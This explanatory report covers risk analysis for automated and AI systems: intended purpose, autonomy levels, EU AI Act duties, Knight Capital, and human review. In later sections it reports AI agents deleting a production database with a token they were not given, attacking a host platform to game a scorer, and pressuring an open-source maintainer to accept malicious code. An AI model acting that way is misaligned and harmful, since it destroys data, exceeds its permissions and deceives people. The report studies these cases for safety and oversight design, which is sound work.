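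Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Most of it involves no malice. For example, a tired doctor might copy a dose from a summary into a prescription without opening the notes. Interaction with other systems is especially relevant when nobody is watching the AI system. If a hospital's dosing program starts taking its input from the summaries, the summariser becomes part of a dosing system, although nobody chose to misuse it.

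Under ISO 12100, a machinery safety standard, analysts first determine the limits of the machine: who will operate it and for what, how much space it needs, how long its parts last, and which materials it can process. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* begins risk identification for AI with the same step, but describes it as harder. People tend to use AI for complex tasks in complex surroundings, which nobody can describe completely, so the specification stays vague and the system may come to operate outside it.

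Some limits are still easy to write down, such as which benefits the agency's overnight program may suspend, how old the payroll data may be, and how many payments the program may stop in one night. The agency also has to decide how anyone would find out that the program had exceeded those limits. Because the program runs without an official who might notice that the payroll file is three months old, it has to check the date itself and refuse to run if the data is too old.

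### One model, three uses

Suppose a hospital licenses a language model and considers three jobs for it. The table gives a rough first analysis of each.

| Use | People affected | Time to intervene | Can anyone undo the act? | Autonomy that could be defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical notes | The patient, and the doctor who relies on the summary | Minutes to hours, until the doctor acts on it | The summary, yes; treatment based on it, not always | The model writes summaries unaided, and a doctor makes every treatment decision |
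| Booking appointments | The patient, and others waiting for the same slots | Usually days or weeks | Usually, by rebooking, though a long delay may do lasting harm | The model books routine appointments unaided, and staff monitor it and handle urgent cases |
| Changing drug doses without approval | The patient receiving the drug | Seconds to hours, depending on the drug | Not once the patient has received the drug, although some drugs have antidotes | None for a general model; a specialised controller might adjust one drug within a prescriber's limits |

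The main danger with summaries is omission. A fluent summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy looks just as good as a complete one, so the doctor sees no reason to intervene, even with time to do so. Asking the doctor to approve the summary would therefore help little. It would be better if ordinary software copied the allergies directly from the patient's record and each statement in the summary linked to the note it came from.

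Most mistakes by a hospital's booking assistant only cause inconvenience. But some patients will tell it about their symptoms, and one of them may mention chest pain while asking for an appointment in three weeks. The hospital can foresee this, so the assistant needs a way to pass such a patient to a nurse at once. If the hospital also lets the assistant decide who should be seen first, it is using the assistant for triage and needs a new analysis.

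Changing doses is the hardest use to defend. An overdose of a strong opioid can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, and a nurse who reads the log an hour later cannot correct that. This doesn't mean a person must approve every change of dose. Automated insulin pumps already adjust doses every few minutes, including while the user sleeps. Their makers can defend this because the pump delivers one drug, responds to one measurement, keeps within set limits, and can return to a preset rate if the sensor fails. A language model with permission to alter any prescription has none of these restrictions.

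Even if the model is equally accurate in all three jobs, a 1% error rate would be a nuisance in the booking office but could kill people on the ward.

### Weighing influence against consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a quick method for comparing uses, adapted from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The analyst rates two factors, influence and consequence, as low, medium or high. Influence is how much weight the system's output carries compared with other evidence, such as an expert's judgement. Consequence is the harm a wrong decision could cause, taking into account how severe and how probable that harm is and whether anyone could detect the error first.

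A matrix combines the two ratings into one of five risk levels: low, low-medium, medium, medium-high and high. Each step up in either factor raises the result by one level. At the highest level, a person keeps authority over the decision and the system only assists. In the middle, a person approves each output before it takes effect. At the lower levels, the system works alone while a person monitors it.

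Kandikatla and Radeljić rate automated loan approval as high in both influence and consequence, so a loan officer should make the final decision. They rate software that predicts which students will struggle as high in influence but medium in consequence, and teachers should review its predictions before acting on them. They rate appointment scheduling as low-medium, so it can run under supervision.

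The method is useful because it distinguishes a product from its use, and so catches changes in risk that an analyst who looked only at the product would miss. If a doctor reads both the summary and the notes, the hospital's summariser has medium influence and, combined with high consequence, a medium-high risk. If doctors stop reading the notes, the influence and the risk both become high, even though the software hasn't changed.

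Applying the method consistently is harder. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the scheduler medium influence because it makes no safety-critical decisions, but that is a reason for a low consequence rating. By their definition, a scheduler that books patients without other evidence has high influence, which would raise its risk to medium. They allow either approval or monitoring at that level, so the hospital couldn't tell from the rating whether it needs someone to approve the bookings.

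The matrix also doesn't account for how quickly a decision must be made. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person to confirm or command safety-critical manoeuvres in self-driving cars, such as avoiding a collision, but nobody can approve an emergency stop in the fraction of a second available. The insulin pump would also fail their test because its influence and consequence are both high, yet waking the user every few minutes for approval would do little to make it safer. When a decision is both dangerous and urgent, the designers have to set strict limits in advance or not use the system for that task.

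### Narrowing the task and changing the setting

A narrower use can remove a risk without anyone improving the model, as with the robot arm that may grip only listed workpieces. Steimers and Schneider attribute this to the "state space", all the situations a system has to handle, which is much smaller for workpieces than for people.

Restricting a robot arm to gripping permitted workpieces keeps it from gripping a person, but it could still hit someone while carrying a workpiece. The factory therefore still needs a barrier or a speed limit. An analyst who narrows a task has to check which hazards the new wording covers.

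Moving a system to a new setting can add risk. Steimers and Schneider consider what would happen if a workplace safety system used software that identifies people in social-media photographs. The software might fail to recognise workers in helmets and protective clothing because its training data included few or no such pictures. The workplace also demands greater precision, because failing to detect a worker near a machine could lead to an injury rather than just a missing photo label.

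The setting can also change while the system stays in place. In another of their examples, a model uses measurements from a distance sensor to work out how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the safe distance increases, but the model still receives the same measurements and gives the same answers. The company would need to treat the new speed as a change of use and repeat the analysis.

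According to the European Commission, an organisation can take on the duties of a provider under the AI Act if it changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the hospital turned its booking assistant into a dosing system, it could no longer leave the risk analysis to the company that sold it the assistant.

### When the user decides the purpose

A general-purpose agent is difficult to analyse because its users decide what it is for when they use it. Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its records, calendar and prescribing software, and a nurse asks it to get a patient ready to go home. The agent might summarise the notes, book a follow-up appointment and change the patient's medication. This ordinary request would include all three uses in the table, though the nurse may have had only the first two in mind.

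Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how people will use the models. Users know what they plan to do with a model, but they may not know about its weaknesses and may think of new uses later, so nobody can write a complete analysis before release.

Providers can respond by limiting the permitted uses, and the Commission's draft guidelines give them a reason to do so. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The provider then has to either meet the requirements for high-risk systems or describe concrete limits in all its materials.

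Written limits alone will not stop an agent, or a user in a hurry, from exceeding them. Reed and colleagues argue that organisations have to restrict an agent's scope by technical means, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. In the hospital, this could mean withholding the password for the prescribing software. This would make the agent less useful, which gives the hospital a reason to relax the limit later.

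Another approach is to decide what an agent may do separately from what it can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil does this. Reviewers first rate a system's capability from 1 to 5, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then choose a permitted level of autonomy, also from 1 to 5, and lower it until they consider the risk acceptable. At level 1 the system performs single tasks on command, at level 2 it only advises, and at level 3 it acts under supervision. At level 4 it pursues a goal without approval for each step, and at level 5 it acts alone within policies that people have set. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company should redesign the application before using it.

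ExxonMobil runs two of its systems below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors and could work at level 4, but the company keeps it at level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can take back a badly sized piece of equipment once it is down a well.

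These cases show that a company can restrict a system to a level below its capability, and that reversibility is a practical reason to do so. Zheng and colleagues also present them as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively, which is harder to accept without comparing accidents or errors at different levels. Both systems have a fairly settled purpose. A single permitted level is less informative for the hospital agent, which might need level 4 for appointments and level 2 for prescriptions.

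A hospital can deal with that by analysing types of action instead of purposes. It may not know why a user will want the agent to open the calendar, but it knows that reading a record, moving an appointment and changing a dose have different effects. Liu and colleagues rate several such features, including which actions an agent can perform, how many systems it can reach, how many people a mistake could affect, and whether anyone could reverse the mistake. The hospital could let its agent read records freely, let it move appointments if it logs each change, and block every change of dose until a prescriber approves.

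However, an action's effects also depend on its purpose. Cancelling an appointment is trivial for a routine eye test but dangerous for chemotherapy. Several harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one, as when an agent reads a diagnosis, finds an employer's address and sends an email. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, under the Commission's draft the rules for high-risk systems apply to connected agents if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Zheng and colleagues likewise rate the capability of the whole system, because several limited agents can together achieve what none could alone.

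The three approaches work best together. Cautious default permissions can be based on the type of action while the purpose is unknown. Once the hospital has analysed a particular use, it can relax a permission for that use, for example by letting the agent cancel eye tests but not chemotherapy. The agent may still misunderstand which use it is in, so the calendar software should check the type of appointment, rather than leaving this check to the agent's instructions.

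### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that not every level of autonomy has a suitable use. They compare agents with increasing control over their own operation, from systems that only process a user's input to systems that can write and run new code without human constraints, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Safety risks worry them most, because an agent that can act freely can cause harm that its developers never considered. They recommend systems that keep some human control, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

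In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability and operating environment. They recommend close user control for high-stakes expert work and consider occasional approval suitable for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. Full autonomy might be justified in a closed simulation, or where human intervention would demonstrably make the results worse.

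Under a proposed scheme of "autonomy certificates", an independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate. Like the limits set for a machine, the certificate would tie permission to the conditions of use.

The disagreement is limited. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and even their fully autonomous agent has an emergency off-switch. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents without human constraints, and an insulin pump that adjusts one drug within fixed limits is not such an agent. Both groups could accept the pump and reject an agent with unrestricted access to a hospital's software.

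They differ more over whether a restriction will last. Deciding how much autonomy to allow for each use assumes that somebody knows the use, that the deployer doesn't remove the approval step to save time, and that the agent stays within its limits. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into another company's platform, which counts against the last assumption. These assumptions are most doubtful for a general agent with many tools, and where they are doubtful, the argument of Mitchell and colleagues is persuasive. Their argument is much weaker for narrow systems with limits that other software or hardware enforces. Liu and colleagues add that a general argument against full autonomy gives organisations no repeatable way to classify the agents they already have.

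### When a purpose brings legal duties

The intended purpose also determines which legal duties apply under the AI Act. Article 6 classifies two groups of systems as high-risk, and these face the strictest requirements of any permitted systems. The first group covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product. Software that changes drug doses would probably fall into this group as a medical device. The second group covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit, and deciding who receives public benefits.

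The benefits agency's use is on that list, but its overnight program may still fall outside the Act. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system has to infer from its input how to produce an output, and a program that only compares two figures and applies a rule written by officials may not do that. The Act would apply if the agency replaced the program with a model that had learned from past cases, although a wrongly suspended payment would hurt the claimant equally either way.

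A system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming claims by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's documents.

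Systems that profile people are not exempt. A model that estimates how likely each claimant is to commit fraud would therefore remain high-risk, even if it only prepared a list for officials.

Adding a person does not remove high-risk status either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. Article 14 of the Act instead makes human oversight one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) adds that the type of human involvement can still help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. The guidelines' approach avoids a weakness of Narayanan and Nagaraj's bank scoring scheme, in which adding an approver could move an agent from the top tier to the bottom one.

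Article 9 requires the provider of every high-risk AI system to have a risk management system and keep it up to date for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the AI system as intended. It then evaluates those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, considers what monitoring after release has revealed, and adopts measures to reduce them. It also has to test the AI system against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose.

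Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the benefits agency halves its reviewing staff, the provider may be unable to reduce the resulting risk. A complete analysis therefore needs input from the deployer, who knows how many people will be on duty and how much time they will have.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. According to the Commission's draft, the rules apply to most systems already on the market only if their design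 changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation to another section of the AI Act's Annex I because applying the two laws together might have led to overlaps. AI in a factory robot will therefore come mainly under the machinery rules, while dosing software remains subject to both medical-device law and the AI Act.

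The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL reports that legislators postponed the dates so that technical standards and national authorities would be ready before enforcement began. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a risk management standard for Article 9, prEN 18228. Providers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet the article's requirements only once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, providers have to work from the text of Article 9. ISO/IEC 23894 can help with the procedure but is not a full substitute, because, like ISO 31000, it starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas Article 9 starts from the health, safety and rights of people the system may harm.

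## How do errors turn into harm when nobody steps in?

An error in an automated system causes harm only if it takes effect before anyone notices, stops or undoes it. If an official restores a wrongly suspended benefit the same morning, the claimant loses little. When nobody can step in, the harm depends on how fast the system acts, how many decisions share the flaw, whether its actions can be undone, and how much conditions have changed since anyone tested it. With AI agents, it also depends on how the agent chooses to reach its goal.

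### Speed: Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without human approval. The router followed fixed rules, so few people would now call it AI, but an AI system could turn an error into harm in the same way.

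On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order router kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the official findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million.

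Senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted shares piling up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, gave no alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce it. Only an automatic stop could have enforced it. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading but had not connected this limit to one.

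The staff then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. Halting a system takes much less knowledge than repairing it, because the operator only has to know that something is badly wrong. But a halt would have interrupted legitimate orders, and the SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Staff had an earlier chance to step in, when they had more time to respond. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

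Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they would have otherwise, while others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

### One flaw in every decision

The same defective code processed all 212 orders. Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held the defective code, an old trading function that was activated by every order arriving there with a particular setting. The other seven servers handled their orders correctly at first.

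Human clerks working through 212 orders would probably have made a few different mistakes, and some would have noticed their colleagues' errors. The defective code made the same mistake every time, so comparing its decisions with one another would not have revealed the error.

When systems share a flaw, an attempted repair can also spread the error. Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting to the previous version is a common response to a failed update, but here the previous version contained the defect, so the seven servers began making the same error as the eighth.

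A check can catch a flaw of this kind only if it uses information from outside the faulty part. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which would have shown millions coming out for 212 going in. A benefits agency can use a similar check by limiting the number of suspensions in one night, which can halt the run even though it can't identify the flaw.

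### Drift after testing

The defective function had once worked. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest the function, so earlier tests no longer showed whether it worked. The change did no harm for seven years because nobody ran the function. In 2012, programmers reused the setting that had once switched it on, this time to activate the new code.

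An unchanged program can cause harm when its inputs change. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to produce automatic price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system and added the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight still could not tell whether its other systems were relying on out-of-date data.

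A system trained on past cases can become less accurate over time without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the benefits agency trains a model when most claimants have one employer and a regular monthly wage. If many of them later take irregular work through several apps, differences between their declarations and the payroll records become common and usually innocent. The model still flags these differences as suspicious, so its error rate rises. Without reviewers, claimants are the first to notice.

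An AI agent's behaviour can also shift as its interactions accumulate. Reed and colleagues cite research on this "runtime behavioural drift". A test before release can miss behaviour that appears only after weeks of work.

### Ordering the causes with STPA

The SEC wrote its findings to show that Knight had broken a rule, and it named several precautions that could have prevented the losses. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by a web engineer, warns against reading the findings as a post-mortem, which should explain how an accident happened. A list of missing precautions is easy to write afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the staff's actions seemed sensible to them at the time.

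System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how harm can arise, preferably before an accident. It treats safety as a problem of control, where the controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that a controller has to keep a process within safety limits and can fail to do so even when every component works as intended.

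Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who commands what, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe, whether because it is missing, wrong, given at the wrong time, stopped too soon or kept on too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that would cause each failure.

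At Knight, the loss was money, and the hazardous state was a router trading without corresponding customer orders. The human commands failed in all four ways.

| Failure of a human command | Knight Capital |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody ordered the router to stop when the account passed its limit, and no automatic control did so instead. |
| Wrong | Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. |
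| Mistimed | The trading stopped only after about 45 minutes, although the first warning emails had arrived before the market opened. |
| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | The technician ended the installation after seven of the eight servers. Staff left the router connected to the market while they looked for the fault. |

The wrong command is the most instructive of these. Removing the new code would have been reasonable if it had been faulty, so more careful staff might have done the same. The actual staff were wrong about what was on the servers, and nothing they saw corrected them. An engineer who accepts this explanation would look for ways to show staff which code each server is running, while one who blames carelessness might only order more training.

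STPA also draws attention to failures that a routine audit can miss. When it announced its settlement with Knight, the SEC (2013) noted that the firm had mostly used its reviews to list existing controls and confirm that they worked, without considering how the router might malfunction. But STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show which failures to address first. Barrett and colleagues also limit their work to a simple control structure and have not yet fully dealt with systems of several AI agents.

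### Unforeseen means: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database, which held its customers' live data, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, published an account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

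Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system. It found login credentials that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a single command, and nine seconds later the volume and the production database were gone.

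The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company.

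Crane wrote as an angry customer before the recovery, and Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, the supplier Crane blamed, but they agree on the main events. They differ on what PocketOS could have done. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its website did not make it obvious which one to choose.

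Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It produced a text that listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this as a confession, but Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible whether or not it is true. The text is therefore weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, though the record of the command is good evidence that it did so.

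One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule's wording didn't cover storage volumes, although its purpose clearly did. Programmers who write such rules have to imagine how an agent might do damage, and an agent that chooses its own means can find a way they didn't think of.

The table separates the agent's acts from the conditions that let them do damage.

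| What the agent did | What allowed it to matter |
|---|---|
| It chose deletion as the answer to a login problem. | Only written instructions discouraged this, and nobody had to approve the deletion. |
| It took a token from an unrelated file. | The token was stored where the agent could read it and had far more power than its purpose required. |
| It sent a command to delete the volume. | Railway's interface for software carried out the command at once and did not ask for confirmation. |
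| It deleted the production database with the volume. | The regular backups were in the same volume, and the newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. |

Either of two changes would have prevented the loss without improving the agent's judgement. If the token had worked only for web addresses, the same command would have produced an error message. If the deletion had taken effect after a delay, Crane, who contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, could have had it cancelled.

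Even with better permissions, the agent's behaviour still matters. An agent that treats deletion as a repair will test whatever limits it meets and may look for another route when one is closed. Permissions and backups determine how much damage a bad choice can do, but they are needed more often when the agent makes more bad choices. Crane, too, concludes that written instructions are not enough without technical limits.

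### Acts that nobody can undo

Before the PocketOS incident, a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request through the software interface had no such period. People were therefore better protected than programs, even though they are more likely to hesitate before deleting something. Railway has since applied the 48 hours to both. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

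Whether an error can be undone therefore often depends on the system's design, and an organisation can make some errors reversible before it lets the system run unattended. But a delay only helps if somebody notices the error before the delay ends. If the benefits agency's program deleted the wrong case files on a Friday evening and nobody opened a file until Tuesday, a 48-hour delay would be too short. The agency should base the delay on how long it usually takes to notice a mistake, which is likely to be longer without reviewers.

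A delay can't reverse an act that has already affected someone outside the system. Knight made its trades by mistake, but that did not let it take them back, and it was left with positions worth billions of dollars and the loss on them. An agent likewise can't unsend an email that someone has read, so any check on acts like these has to happen beforehand.

Restoring the original state may not repair the harm either. Railway recovered the bookings, but the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday working without them. A claimant whose benefit is restored after a month may already have borrowed at high interest or lost a flat. An analyst who rates an act as reversible should ask how long the reversal takes and what happens to the affected person in the meantime.

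### Errors over a long task

The PocketOS agent made one disastrous choice, but errors can also accumulate over a long task. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets all n steps right is p multiplied by itself n times:

P = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. Its chance of having made no errors falls below one half after 69 steps. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each one.

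This is the probability of a run with no errors. An agent succeeds more often than that, because many errors, such as opening the wrong file and closing it again, don't affect the result.

The steps of a real task are also not independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average reliability per step is 99%, and it completes 99% of its tasks without an error. Failed tasks are much rarer than the formula predicts, but every step of a failed task is wrong.

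Dependence between steps can also push the probability of a flawless run below 37%. A developer may measure 99% reliability on short, separate steps, but in a long task the agent may gradually lose track of its earlier instructions. If its reliability fell evenly from 99% at the first step to 97% at the hundredth, the probability of a flawless run would be about 13%.

What an agent does after its first mistake affects how much harm follows, though not the probability of a flawless run, since that run has already failed. Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to continue and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair the damage. People can also make things worse this way, as Knight's staff did when they removed the working code.

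Checking and recovery can improve the figure considerably. Let e be the probability of an error at each step, c the share of errors that a check notices, and r the share of the noticed errors that someone or something puts right before they do harm. If the steps are otherwise independent, the probability of finishing with no uncorrected error is:

P = (1 − e × (1 − c × r))ⁿ

The table uses invented checks for a task of 100 steps with a 1% probability of error at each.

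| Check at every step | c | r | Probability of no uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 37% |
| Notices half of the errors, and all of those are corrected | 0.5 | 1 | 61% |
| Notices 90%, but only half of those are corrected in time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Notices 90%, and all of those are corrected | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |

An accurate check followed by poor recovery does slightly worse here than a mediocre check followed by perfect recovery. If an act cannot be undone, r is zero for any check that comes after it, however good the check is.

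The check also has to be able to produce a different answer from the agent's. An agent that wrongly assumes a volume holds only test data may repeat the error when asked to check its own plan, because it starts from the same assumption. A separate program that looks up which service is using the volume would not depend on that assumption.

Checking and saving work at intervals reduces how much an agent must redo after an error. Consider a 100-step task with a 1% chance of error at each step. If a perfect check comes only at the end and the agent has to start again after any error, it needs about 273 steps on average to complete the task correctly. With a check and a saved copy every ten steps, it needs about 111. This works only if a failed attempt has no lasting effects, so it suits drafting a document better than sending payments.

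### Two tests in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity challenges and meant to keep each one isolated from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files anyway. About 700 joined the attack.

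Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Nobody had foreseen this approach, and the investigators report that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

The incident also shows that when agents can communicate, one agent's discovery becomes available to the rest, so their errors are no longer independent. A test of a single agent would not have revealed this, or that some agents would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

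The conditions limit how far these findings apply. The agents were working on hacking challenges, and many had no legitimate way to succeed. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary of the same investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied the ones that communicated, so the figures don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

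The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran the second test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents worked on a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

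Nobody at AISI prevented the code from being accepted. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. For the three days before that, the outcome depended on strangers who had never agreed to supervise the agent. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in this and the other test incidents of that summer.

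AISI's precautions had also become outdated. It had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the models were not commercially available in that form. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made success within the rules appear impossible, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, but this is not a reliable rate even for the test, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

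It is also unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in simulated repetitions of the test, the model frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent will avoid an action just because it correctly answers, when asked, that the action would cause harm.

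## Does putting a person in the loop remove the risk?

Organisations that can't trust an AI system to avoid harm usually have a person check its decisions. This reduces the risk if the reviewer has time to look for errors, understands the case, notices the errors, has the authority to overrule the system, and uses that authority. If any of these conditions fails, most of the risk can remain without the organisation realising it.

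### Why review looks like a good safeguard

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. The idea is that the system assists, a person reviews the output, and somebody stays accountable. Spatola doubts it is that simple, but a reviewer can know things that a system doesn't. If a large employer files its payroll a week late, the benefits agency's program may flag hundreds of claimants, while an official who has heard about the delay will recognise that the flags have a single cause.

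The argument is stronger for AI agents because tests before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

Review has also helped in practice. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented statements, in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these hallucinations, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. The reviewers were specialists working in their own field, and they often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The trial didn't test AMIE alone, so its results don't measure how much of the model's risk the doctors removed.

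*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks three ways a reviewer can contribute, from least to most demanding. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to override the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

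### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why even a handover is hard. Designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. They often gave little thought to supporting the operator in those tasks.

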